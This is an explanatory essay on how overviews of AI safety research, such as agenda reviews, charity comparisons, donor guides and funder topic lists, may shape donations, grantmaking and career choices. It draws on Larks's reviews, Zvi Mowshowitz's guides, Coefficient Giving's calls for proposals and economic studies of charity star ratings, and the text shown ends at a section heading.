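# How overviews of AI safety research affect funding, career choice and the popularity of research agendas

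## What is a field overview, and how could it change what gets funded and studied?

A field overview is any document or site that lists, sorts or compares the work in a field, such as a review, survey, map, directory or annotated reading list. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, has many overviews for its size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them in technical work, counting only people at organisations known for AI safety. The *Methodology* page of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an overview of the technical work by the research group Arb Research, lists eighteen other attempts to map the field. Most overviews are meant to help people make decisions about money or careers, but it is hard to establish whether they change those decisions.

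Many overviews sort research agendas, which are lines of work with a shared aim or method, usually spread over several papers, people and organisations. In machine unlearning, for example, researchers try to delete particular knowledge from a trained AI model, such as virology that could help someone build a weapon, without retraining the model from scratch. Arb Research lists eighteen outputs on unlearning, names sixteen people and one critique, and estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on it full time. The funders it names include a philanthropic foundation, two government institutes and several AI companies. A donor who wants to support unlearning has to find a person or an organisation to fund, and somebody has to decide which of their projects count as unlearning.

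Overviews come in several kinds. A charity comparison helps donors decide where to give, as in the yearly *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* by a writer known as Larks. A review of agendas describes lines of research, and Arb Research's covers about seventy, with roughly two hours' work on each. A map of organisations shows which ones exist and what they do. *Map of AI Safety v2* announced an online map with 16 categories, from advocacy to video, and a section for discontinued projects. A funder's topic list describes the work the funder wants to pay for, usually in a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 topics. An academic survey organises the literature for other researchers. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses four headings: learning from feedback, learning when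 conditions change, assurance and governance.

These documents are written for different readers. A private donor has to choose an organisation or a fund, often without the training to judge the research. A grantmaker, who decides on grants professionally, has to judge incoming proposals and work out which other kinds to seek. A newcomer needs a problem to work on and a supervisor. *AI Alignment* was announced in the hope that it would give AI researchers from outside the field a starting point, and Arb Research wants to help new researchers learn their options and the existing criticisms of each.

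### Who pays for the work, and who gets to do it

AI companies pay for much of the research. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people, most of them inside the companies, work on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of a model's behaviour through training. Much of the money from outside the companies is philanthropic, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

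Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grantseekers, donors and grantmakers in the field, lists thirteen funders. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, a little over half of it from Coefficient Giving, though many of the figures are best guesses and some of the money appears in two rows. Only six of the funders take general applications, and together they expected to give about $142 million. The others mostly look for grantees themselves or invite proposals on topics they choose. An overview would therefore have to persuade grantmakers, not just small donors, to change where most of the money goes.

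People often enter the field through courses and fellowships. Coefficient Giving refers people who are still learning about the field to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and to the careers advice of 80,000 Hours. Research fellowships such as MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time, come later. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 intake and 126 (5.7%) received an offer. Applicants first selected broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, and the 804 who passed the early screening then chose particular mentors. In its call for the following winter, MATS (2026) encouraged applicants to read a page on each track that describes the research agenda and the mentors, so the application process includes a small field overview.

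Choosing an agenda does not guarantee a job in it, though. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field has too few senior people to supervise the juniors who want to join. It also found that employers learn more from working with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong recommendation, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Both findings limit how much an overview can increase the size of an agenda. If an agenda has four mentors with two places each, a favorable overview might triple the number of applicants, but only eight could join. Those eight might be stronger researchers, but counting the people working on the agenda would not show that.

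### Awareness, endorsement and framing

An overview could affect these decisions in three ways. The simplest is by making readers aware that an agenda exists, which can help most when few people have heard of the work. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, included "externalized reasoning oversight" in their summary table. This means getting an AI to reason in ordinary language and then checking the reasoning. They put its scale at about one person's summer project, with some others working along the same lines. A newcomer in 2022 could easily have missed it. But compilers also tend to overlook obscure work. Arb Research tries to include early-stage projects but concedes that it mostly ends up with legible work, the kind an outsider can easily identify and assess, such as a published paper on a well-defined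 problem.

Endorsement can affect even readers who already know an agenda, because they take its place on the list as a sign of approval. Authors often warn against this. Larsen and Lifland told readers that the length of a summary depended on how much they knew about an approach, not on the approach's quality, and Arb Research cautions that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against them. The inference is still natural, and sometimes reasonable. Arb Research kept about 800 of some 3,300 candidate links, and presumably some of those it dropped deserved to be left out. A funder's list makes the approval explicit, since Open Philanthropy promised to give priority to applications that fell within its topics. Researchers can respond to that promise even if they agree with none of the funder's reasoning.

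Overviews also frame the field, because their categories determine which kinds of research a reader compares. Open Philanthropy put unlearning under adversarial machine learning, beside the search for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do things its developers tried to prevent. Arb Research put it under black-box safety, which covers methods that work on a model's behaviour without looking inside it, although its entry describes unlearning as a mixture of black-box and white-box approaches. A grantmaker who wanted to fund the best work in each category would compare unlearning with different alternatives depending on which overview they used.

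Categories also change over time and differ between overviews. Arb Research's 2024 review divided the field into control and understanding at the top level, but the 2025 review used black-box and white-box, partly to keep up with changes in the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the order of an engineering project, with risk assessment first and the building of trustworthy systems after it. Larsen and Lifland grouped work by organisation or research group, so interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, appears in separate rows for Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood. Someone using their table to choose an employer sees three teams, whereas someone reading a review organised by agenda sees one line of work with three teams in it. Framing is probably the hardest of the three routes to detect, because it can affect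 readers even when the list of entries stays the same.

### Influence and reflection

An overview can influence a field by changing what people do, or reflect it by recording what they were doing anyway. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter directly.

There is good reason to expect overviews to reflect a lot of what is already happening in the field. Arb Research gathers a year's papers and posts and sorts them into agendas. It puts agendas with no public output that year at the bottom and inactive ones in a graveyard, so a busy agenda gets its place because it is already active. Unlearning shows how hard it can be to separate a review's effect from earlier funding. Open Philanthropy, later called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on unlearning in early 2025. At the end of that year, Arb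 Research listed the agenda and named Coefficient Giving among its funders. Coefficient Giving had also paid for the review. If unlearning grew in 2026, anyone who credited the review would have to account for the fact that a large funder was already backing the agenda before the review came out.

If an agenda grows faster than others after an overview lists it, the listing may not be the cause. In an invented example, agenda A has 20 researchers at the start of a year and agenda B has 5. A new overview includes only agendas with at least ten researchers, so it lists A but not B. A year later A has 30 researchers and B has 6. A grew by half and B by a fifth, but the effect of the listing depends on how many researchers each would have had if nobody had written the overview, which these figures don't show.

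| Without the overview | Researchers in A | Researchers in B | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps growing by half a year, as before | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A's growth slows | 24 | 6 | +6 | 0 |
| Two newcomers join B instead of A | 28 | 8 | +2 | −2 |

If A was already growing by half every year, the overview only reflected that growth. If A's growth was about to slow, the overview brought in six people. If two newcomers switched from B to A after reading it, the overview changed two careers but added nobody to the field. Comparing A with B would then exaggerate the benefit to A, because each switch adds one person to A and also removes one from B.

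Comparing an agenda's funding before and after it appears in an overview doesn't reliably show the overview's effect either, because funding for the field is growing so fast. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are about six times those of 2024. An agenda that appeared in an overview in 2024 and kept the same share of that funding would have about six times as much two years later, even if the overview had no effect.

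Records from the years before the listing would help to tell steady growth from a sudden change, as long as the author did not include A because of news about its future, such as an upcoming large grant. Groups that an author missed by accident also make a fairer comparison than groups left out for being small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, for example, omitted several organisations, including Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. When readers pointed this out, the author replied that these groups had not come up in the search. The comparison is still imperfect, because funders may have overlooked the same groups.

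If an overview gives scores, a researcher can use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. For example, if a charity rater gives four stars for scores of 90 and above, charities scoring 89.9 and 90.1 are nearly the same, so a jump in donations at 90 probably comes from the extra star. Most AI safety overviews choose entries by judgement, without a cut-off. An author could create a better comparison by drawing lots among borderline entries, because only chance would then decide which ones went in. With perhaps a dozen borderline agendas a year, the result would be very noisy, and people moving between agendas would still blur the comparison.

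The remaining option is to ask people. One reader commented under *Map of AI Safety v2* that the site's short donation guide had led them to make a small donation, but said they did not know whether the map itself was useful. Testimony like this links a particular page to a particular decision, which growth figures cannot do. But that reader might otherwise have given the money elsewhere, and people who were not influenced by a page seldom write in to say so. The question is harder for grantmakers to answer, because so much else goes into their choices. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page, which describes a placement there, writing one section of a request for proposals usually takes a long literature review and the opinions of many outsiders. A grantmaker who had read an overview during that process might not know what difference it made.

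## Have charity comparisons moved donors' money?

Some donors have told the writer of a charity comparison that it helped them, but nobody has worked out how much money such comparisons have moved in AI safety. The best evidence in that field comes from authors and donors describing their own decisions. Economists have measured how star ratings affect donations to ordinary charities, with estimates ranging from no effect to an increase of about 20%.

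### Larks's reviews, 2016 to 2021

Larks published a comparison of AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. He likened his role to those of a securities analyst and GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors. He read the research each organisation had produced that year and compared it with the organisation's budget, which gave a rough idea of what an average donation bought. He concentrated on papers, partly because outreach is much harder to measure and partly because he thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers.

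He also estimated how urgently each organisation needed money. In the 2018 edition he used this formula:

reserves (in years) = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget − funding already committed for that year)

An organisation with $1.5 million in hand and a $2 million budget, $1 million of it already committed, would have a year and a half of reserves. Larks was reluctant to accept that any organisation needed more than a year. A reader objected that an organisation with one fundraising drive a year would then come close to bankruptcy every year, and Larks conceded that 18 months might be fairer. By 2021 his standard was about 18 months. He warned that the figures were only suggestive, because some organisations disclosed far more about their finances than others.

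The 2018 edition shows how Larks used this material to decide where to donate. He had given for many years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on AI safety, but decided that he could not in good faith do so again that year. MIRI had just announced that it would keep most of its results secret by default, and it had published almost nothing that year. Larks accepted that secrecy might be right, since some results could help people build dangerous systems, but he thought donors could not tell secret progress from a lack of progress. He suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it, but he knew of no such arrangement. MIRI also had a budget of about $4.8 million for 2019 and roughly a year and a half of expenses in reserve.

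Larks gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, whose work he had reviewed in detail for the first time. Its quality and volume impressed him, and he thought CHAI had more room for funding than the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. He also gave to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he compared with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both worked on several kinds of risk and mainly wrote about strategy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had a far smaller budget, and Larks was not sure that the Cambridge centre had produced more.

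That second choice depended heavily on which publications he counted. The Cambridge centre's director replied with a list of 14 more from the same period, many of them on subjects other than AI, such as biodiversity. The list might have changed the mind of a donor who cared about every global risk, but a donor interested only in AI could reasonably ignore most of it.

Larks published his choices in rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. It takes seconds to decode, but it keeps readers from seeing his choices by accident before they reach their own conclusions. He wrote that he hoped to encourage independent decisions. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, gave the 2018 edition a prize and praised him for hiding his choices.

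The cipher also makes his influence harder to measure. A reader might study the entry on MIRI, decide that Larks was too strict about secrecy, and donate to MIRI. The review would then have helped to cause a donation that went against his advice, and a count of gifts only to CHAI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute would miss it.

The reviews most clearly affected Larks's own donations. He stopped giving to MIRI after trying to assess its work that year, and he chose CHAI in the first year he looked at it closely. His views on letting others choose recipients also changed. In 2018 he declined to give through the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing money from Elon Musk, because he preferred to choose recipients himself. He was also sceptical about the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers choose grants on donors' behalf, because it had been slow to make grants, but he gave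 his money to it in 2021.

After six years of comparing organisations, Larks concluded that his money would do more good if someone else chose the recipients. By then he had fewer attractive alternatives. Many of the organisations he thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money for their plans, and others disclosed too little for him to judge. The Centre for the Governance of AI had about $3.5 million in cash and was not actively seeking donations, and FHI's university had banned it from fundraising. Larks also valued the Long-Term Future Fund's support for individual researchers, whom most donors would struggle to find and assess.

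The 2021 edition was the last. Larks had shared draft sections with ten organisations in 2018 and more than twenty in 2021, when he was also looking for a research assistant. He later described the reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and said he had never been sure how many people they helped. The reviews received a lot of "karma", the forum's upvotes, but so did posts that took much less effort.

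Someone asked Larks whether any donors had benefited from the reviews or made specific decisions because of them. He replied that some had, and that they sometimes told him years afterwards, but generally without saying how large the effect was. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, though Larks knew of nothing that Suleyman had done as a result. In the 2021 edition, he had asked readers to tell him, and any organisation they gave to, if it informed their donations, but he still had no figure for the effect. Manifund offered to pay him retrospectively, or to commission editions for 2022 and 2023, which suggests that at least one funding organisation wanted the reviews to continue.

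His account is good evidence that the reviews influenced someone, but it doesn't show whether they redirected thousands of dollars or millions, or whether anyone gave more than they otherwise would have.

### The guides of Zvi Mowshowitz and Michael Dickens

More recent guides have had narrower aims. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, published *The Big Nonprofits Post* in 2024 so that other donors could use what he had learned from his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF asks a panel of recommenders to help allocate its donors' money. The post reported more than twice as many applications as in 2021, when Mowshowitz had struggled to find enough good ones. Nearly all the applicants wanted to expand.

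In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) sorted organisations by cause and gave each one a confidence level. "High" means he knew enough to be confident that the organisation was at least a good choice. "Medium" and "low" mean readers should do more research themselves, though he stressed that even a low rating was high praise. He also estimated whether each organisation could use less than about $250,000 in extra funding, up to about $2 million, or more than that. A companion website lets donors sort the list by confidence, funding needed or mission.

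Readers can easily mistake these levels for grades of quality. Zvi had slightly less confidence in organisations he had last investigated in 2024, only because his information was old. A medium rating might therefore mean that he had doubts about the work, or that he had not investigated the organisation recently. A donor choosing between a high and a medium entry would need to read the text to find out which.

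Omissions are even harder to interpret. Zvi silently left out organisations that he thought would use additional money poorly or that he expected his honest opinion to hurt. But he also left out some that he hadn't heard of or had no time to look at, and he offered to remove any organisation that asked. Donors therefore can't tell why a charity is missing. Leaving out charities he judged negatively avoids public fights with them, but it withholds the judgements that might save donors the most money.

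Larks had worried about the same habit. He thought it wasteful for every reader to discover separately that a piece of research was poor, and he had seen people he respected take seriously work he considered rubbish. He mostly kept quiet about bad papers anyway, because he disliked conflict and did not want to break the convention on his own. He criticised organisations more openly, including MIRI in 2018.

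Conflicts of interest are also common. Zvi's 2025 guide begins with his own organisation, Balsa Research, which campaigns against the Jones Act, a US shipping law, followed by his blog. He gave both high confidence and joked that he made the rules. His top choice among other people's organisations was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. He disclosed that his writing appears on LessWrong, that he had long known the staff and that he sat on the board of Lightcone's former parent charity.

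Disclosing conflicts of interest lets readers discount a recommendation, but they still have to guess by how much. In a small field, it may be impossible to find a well-informed reviewer without such conflicts. By 2021 Larks had so many, including some he could not reveal, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation he reviewed.

Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about his giving, reviewed AI policy organisations in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) and again in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). In the second review, he admitted that he was not qualified to evaluate the organisations, but he did so because he did not trust anyone else enough to decide for him. He thinks AI safety groups have often appeared to prioritise extinction risk and then done unrelated or even harmful work.

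Dickens wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe, and his verdicts follow from that goal. In 2024 he gave mainly to PauseAI US, which organises protests. He also gave $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests messages about AI risk, but decided against giving more in 2025 because he was less sure about its new project. A donor who thinks a ban is hopeless or undesirable would learn some facts from his reviews but should not copy his choices. Zvi made the same point about his own guide, telling readers not to let him or anyone else decide for them which causes and strategies are best.

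Judgements of MIRI changed a lot between guides. Larks rejected it in 2018 because he couldn't see its research. By 2025 MIRI was promoting a book about the dangers of AI, trying to persuade policymakers, and doing policy research aimed at a ban on superintelligence. Dickens counted it in MIRI's favour that he had liked the organisation for ten years. The two verdicts don't really contradict each other, because MIRI had changed its work and the two men wanted their money to do different things.

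Dickens still relied on somebody else's list to assess whether Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, could use more money. He was prepared to judge Palisade's work for himself, but it did not answer his emails about its finances. SFF had included Palisade on a page of organisations that could use further donations, and he took this as a sign that SFF thought it could spend more money productively. Lists may quite often influence donors in this way, even those who reject the list-maker's judgement.

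People seem to use Zvi's guide in a similar way. On the Effective Altruism Forum, people have recommended it to donors looking for places to give and quoted his descriptions of organisations that advise large donors. They have not reported how much anyone gave as a result.

### Why an unfunded opportunity may be a bad sign

A donor who chooses from a public list of charities faces adverse selection. Other donors tend to fund the best charities first, so those that still need money are worse on average than the list as a whole.

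Suppose 20 projects look equally promising to an outsider, but ten are strong and ten are weak. A large funder investigates them all and supports eight strong ones and two weak ones. Only two of the remaining ten are strong, so an outsider choosing among them at random has a 20% chance of picking a strong project, down from 50% before the funder chose. The remaining projects look as promising as before, but the funder's decision not to support them is evidence against them.

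If the outsider knows of an eleventh strong project, run by a former colleague who has never applied for a grant, its lack of funding is no evidence about its quality, because the funder never saw it. Zvi therefore advised donors to look for opportunities they know about and others don't, especially work that is hard for outsiders to assess but that they understand themselves. Their money is then less likely to replace somebody else's, and they avoid joining an information cascade, in which donors copy one another's choices. He also encouraged staff at AI companies to exchange information with people they trust, but worried that they would hand too many decisions to large organisations.

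This advice implies that people with good private information should often depart from guides like his, and that his guide is most useful to donors who have no such information and would otherwise give at random or not at all.

Adverse selection is weaker when large funders turn work down for reasons other than quality. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, cannot legally pay for political campaigns. By early 2025 it had also stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of LessWrong and MIRI. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. If that is right, a donor can do well by asking large funders what they would like to support but can't. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective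 Altruism Forum, urged individual donors to go further and switch from research charities to lobbying and advocacy groups, on the grounds that the research charities already had plenty of money and the other groups did not.

An organisation can also have a funding gap because it is growing. Zvi listed many that wanted to double their staff, and he argued against giving only to those in danger of closing. If donors did that, an organisation could raise more by leaving its best project unfunded and pleading for help, while one that protected its core work would lose out. He had high confidence in the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, but reported that it needed no money at the time, so a donor who looked only at his confidence ratings would have given it money it didn't need.

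### Donors from the AI companies

The number of potential donors rose sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the seven founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. Many of the company's 5,300 employees will also become millionaires, and Anthropic matches their gifts of shares. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to know how much the guides will affect this money.

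A year earlier, in *Is EA prepared for an influx of new medium sized donors*, Nathan Young (2025) had asked what such people would use. He imagined a senior employee who wanted to give effectively but did not agree with Coefficient Giving's methods and had not researched particular charities. He knew of no clear ranking that would help them. A commenter suggested that people's posts about their donations already amount to a ranking, but the reply was that such a ranking is hard to read or search.

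Another commenter, whose job included advising Anthropic staff, thought donors had plenty of organisations offering to help them within a cause but lacked advice on how to divide their money between causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Anthropic's staff were also extremely short of time. The adviser doubted that a quiz or a table of scores would be enough, because large donors have to decide whether they trust a particular grantmaker. Young still wanted to collect the available estimates and publish the median for each charity.

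For now, many of these donors appear to rely on advisers. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, which a donor adviser wrote in mid-2026, reports that employees of the leading AI companies were each getting up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. The adviser told charities to stop emailing and instead become "legibly excellent", by which he meant earning high ratings from evaluators and grantmakers the employees already trusted, such as Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

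A commenter who had raised money through cold emails objected that this would leave charities waiting for gatekeepers to let them in. She also noted that the author ran an advisory firm and had recommended it in the post. He admitted that his advice was "at best convenient" for an intermediary, but maintained that unsolicited emails rarely work. He has worked with these donors directly, advising on a gift of at least $10 million to global health, but the donors he worked with wanted an adviser. His experience therefore leaves out employees who read a guide at home and donated online.

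Journalists have named some of the same advisers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) expected Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project to benefit from gifts to AI safety. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds.

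Smaller donors get similar advice. In *Should you donate through funds?*, Longview Philanthropy, suryanshm and colleagues (2025) argued that most people should give through a fund run by grantmakers rather than choose organisations themselves. Longview runs such a fund, so it has an interest in donors following this advice, but Larks had reached the same conclusion about his own donations four years earlier. If donors do follow it, charity comparisons will affect where their money goes mostly by influencing fund managers.

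Some organisations combine a guide with a fund. The Effective Institutions Project manages a fund linked to *The Foundation Layer*, a guide to AI safety for large donors. Readers can learn why AI safety needs philanthropy, give to the fund or email its manager for help with a bigger donation. The organisation can count the money the fund receives, which Larks could not do, but it would still have to ask each donor what they would otherwise have done with the money.

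*My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) lists about $460,000 in gifts from a donor who had sold some of his OpenAI shares for the first time. Of that, $360,000 was his own money, more than ten times what he had given in any previous year, and $100,000 came from a budget that Manifund had given him to distribute. He explained several of the gifts by his respect for particular people's thinking, and cited no guide or charity comparison.

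One donor gave $100,000 to Lightcone because, he said, he respected the judgement of its leader, Oliver Habryka. Lightcone was also Zvi's first choice that year, so somebody checking donations against Zvi's guide would count the gift as a success for the guide. But Zvi knew Habryka too, and he and the donor probably agreed because they had similar information about Habryka. The donor might have made the same gift if Zvi had never published a list.

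The donor also regretted some gifts that were based less on his own taste. He had given $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, and about $25,000 for a public debate because he thought the AI safety community as a whole should support them. In hindsight, he would have halved the first gift and skipped the second. He now preferred to spend money according to his own taste in research, mainly by hiring assistants. But few new donors will have spent years developing views about AI research, and those without such views have more reason to consult a guide.

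### Measured effects of star ratings

Economists have had much more data outside AI safety. Charity Navigator, an American organisation, gives charities up to four stars, based largely on their finances and accountability.

Barış Yörük's *Charity Ratings* (2016), a regression discontinuity study of about 5,400 charities, compared those just above and just below the cut-offs between Charity Navigator's star levels. An extra star had little effect on donations across the whole sample, but it raised donations to small charities by close to 20%. Donors may rely more on ratings for small charities because they know less about them.

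Jennifer Mayo, in *Navigating the Notches* (2021), estimated that an extra star raised donations by roughly 6% at the upper ratings. She also found that charities gamed the thresholds, so charities on either side of a cut-off may not be alike. Those that push themselves over it may be more determined and better at raising money, in which case some of the difference in donations comes from their determination and not from the star.

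These results can seem to disagree about whether small or large charities gain more, partly because Yörük's 20% applies to small charities and Mayo's 6% to charities near the top of the scale. The answer also depends on whether one counts percentages or dollars. A 20% increase for a charity that raises $1 million a year is $200,000, while a 6% increase for one that raises $20 million is $1.2 million, six times as much.

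An earlier study, *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Rebecca Szper and Aseem Prakash, 2011), followed 90 nonprofits in Washington State and found that changes in their ratings did not affect donations. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Suppose donations to a typical charity vary by about 30% from year to year, and a researcher compares 45 charities whose ratings rose with 45 whose ratings did not. The standard error of the difference would be about six percentage points, so an effect of 6% would be very hard to distinguish from chance, although one of 20% would probably show up.

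Alexander Brown, Jonathan Meer and Forrest Williams avoided the problem of gaming by running a laboratory experiment for *Social Distance and Quality Ratings in Charity Choice* (2017). They offered participants a menu of ten charities, some of them local, and varied whether the menu included ratings from an outside evaluator. The ratings changed which charities people chose. Unlike these participants, most donors at home have to look for ratings themselves, which could explain how ratings can affect choices in an experiment but have little effect on the average charity's income.

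### From star ratings to AI safety

Yörük's result for small charities is the most relevant to AI safety, where many organisations are small, unfamiliar to the public and hard for outsiders to judge. But reviewers often have the least to say about them. In 2018 Larks had no time to evaluate the Foresight Institute and considered two other groups too new to assess. He argued that new organisations should get money from people who know them well, and that less expert donors should wait for a track record. If reviewers follow this principle, comparisons will often leave out the organisations that would gain most from a favourable review.

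The way AI safety organisations raise money also limits what a guide for individual donors can achieve. A hypothetical organisation might receive $1.8 million a year from two grantmakers and $200,000 from individuals. If a good review raised individual donations by 20%, the organisation would gain $40,000, or 2% of its income. One grantmaker's decision to renew or withdraw its funding could change that income by about twenty times as much. But a single wealthy reader could give more than all the other individuals combined, as the $100,000 gift to Lightcone shows. An average effect across thousands of ordinary charities is little help in predicting how often that will happen.

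An effect of 20% would also be hard to detect in this field, because Larks covered a few dozen organisations at most and one large grant can double a small organisation's income in a year. Zvi's confidence levels somewhat resemble star ratings, but he published no underlying scores, so there is no cut-off to study. His readers also have different goals, whereas Charity Navigator gives everyone the same simple signal.

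AI safety organisations could also game comparisons, even if the percentages don't carry over. Larks judged organisations mainly by their papers, so an organisation that depended on his readers for donations would have a reason to publish more and put less effort into work he couldn't count. He penalised MIRI for its secrecy, but worried that donors who refuse to fund secret research may push people to publish dangerous results. Zvi thought grant applications caused a similar problem, because researchers who constantly have to justify themselves to funders start choosing projects that are easy to explain. He recommended giving trusted individuals money without conditions, which only works for donors who already know whom to trust.

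## Do professional grantmakers rely on overviews?

Professional grantmakers read a lot of research when they decide which topics to fund, and they probably come across field overviews. When they explain particular grants, though, they mostly mention conversations, recommendations from people they trust and private knowledge of the applicants. They also write overviews, and researchers have a financial reason to pay attention to those.

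### Coefficient Giving's list of topics

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. It chose 21 research areas in consultation with technical advisers and grouped them into five clusters. It marked its favourite topics with stars and those with a high bar for funding with daggers. It advised anyone considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally to choose one with a star.

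| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Half the stars went to adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make an AI system behave safely and another tries to break it. The daggers went to new model designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", meaning entirely new ways to align systems far more capable than people.

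A topic marked with a dagger could still be important. Open Philanthropy thought it quite possible that none of the existing approaches would work for superintelligent systems, which is a good reason to want moonshots. But moonshot proposals are hard to judge, and a funder can think a topic vital while expecting to reject most applications. A newcomer who used the list as a guide to the field could easily take the dagger as a judgment of the topic's importance.

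Open Philanthropy also warned that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and that it was not an attempt to name the most important research. Those areas may have included robustness and interpretability, since MATS describes Max Nadeau, one of the team's programme officers, as a former researcher in both. The clusters on adversarial machine learning and model transparency, which largely correspond to those two fields, contain 12 of the 21 areas on the list. Someone with a different background might still have chosen most of those 12, because they were active areas of research at the time.

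Besides reviewing literature and gathering outside opinions for such calls, the team's junior grantmakers may interview experts and assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. To judge neglectedness, they need to know who is already working on a problem, which Arb Research's reviews estimate. An overview could therefore save a grantmaker some searching, but it would help less with tractability, which depends more on expert judgement.

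Open Philanthropy used this kind of knowledge in the call's entry on finding "features", the concepts that a neural network represents internally. It wanted to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied method. The evaluators might have learned from an overview how popular the method was, but anyone working in interpretability at the time would already have known.

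The finished call was itself an overview of the field. A companion guide gave the related work, key papers and example projects for each area, so a student could use the guide as a reading list without applying for a grant.

### What the call funded

Outsiders can't compare the list with the grants that followed, because the published grant titles are too vague. Open Philanthropy's grants page, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research" and $660,000 to MATS for "AI Safety Research Expenses". Neither title identifies one of the 21 areas or shows whether the grant came through the call.

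Recipients' announcements help only a little. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for work to make AI agents safer and more reliable. The work could fit several areas on the list, and the grant may be unrelated to the call. Manifund counted 226 published grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 and did not know the total value of the unpublished ones.

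Better titles would not show why the starred areas received the share of money they did. If they had received 70%, for example, that could be because evaluators favoured those proposals, applicants followed the advice to choose a starred area, or most researchers already worked in those areas. To distinguish these explanations, Coefficient Giving would have to publish the number of applications in each area, including unsuccessful ones, and some information about applicants' previous work.

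The amount of money also changed when the list appeared. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million. The call covered a somewhat different range of work, but its $40 million budget was more than three times as large. If the listed areas grew afterwards, much of the growth may have come from the larger budget rather than the list.

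Even so, the team probably gave out most of its money outside the call. MATS reports that the technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. If Open Philanthropy spent what it had planned on the call, that was at most about a quarter of the total, though it was willing to spend substantially more on good applications.

Coefficient Giving has since moved further away from open calls. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its grantmakers explained that the AI teams fund incoming proposals, renew earlier grants and create new grantees. They create a grantee by identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the founder start an organisation. The teams had put more effort into creating grantees because many gaps had attracted no good applications, and they had closed a call for proposals to free up staff. The gaps included a credible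 scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That was four times the planned 2025 budget for all 21 areas of the call. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after its first conversation with him. A good overview might have helped the staff notice that such organisations were missing, but it could not have shown whether Irving or Tsimerman was the right person to run one.

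### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

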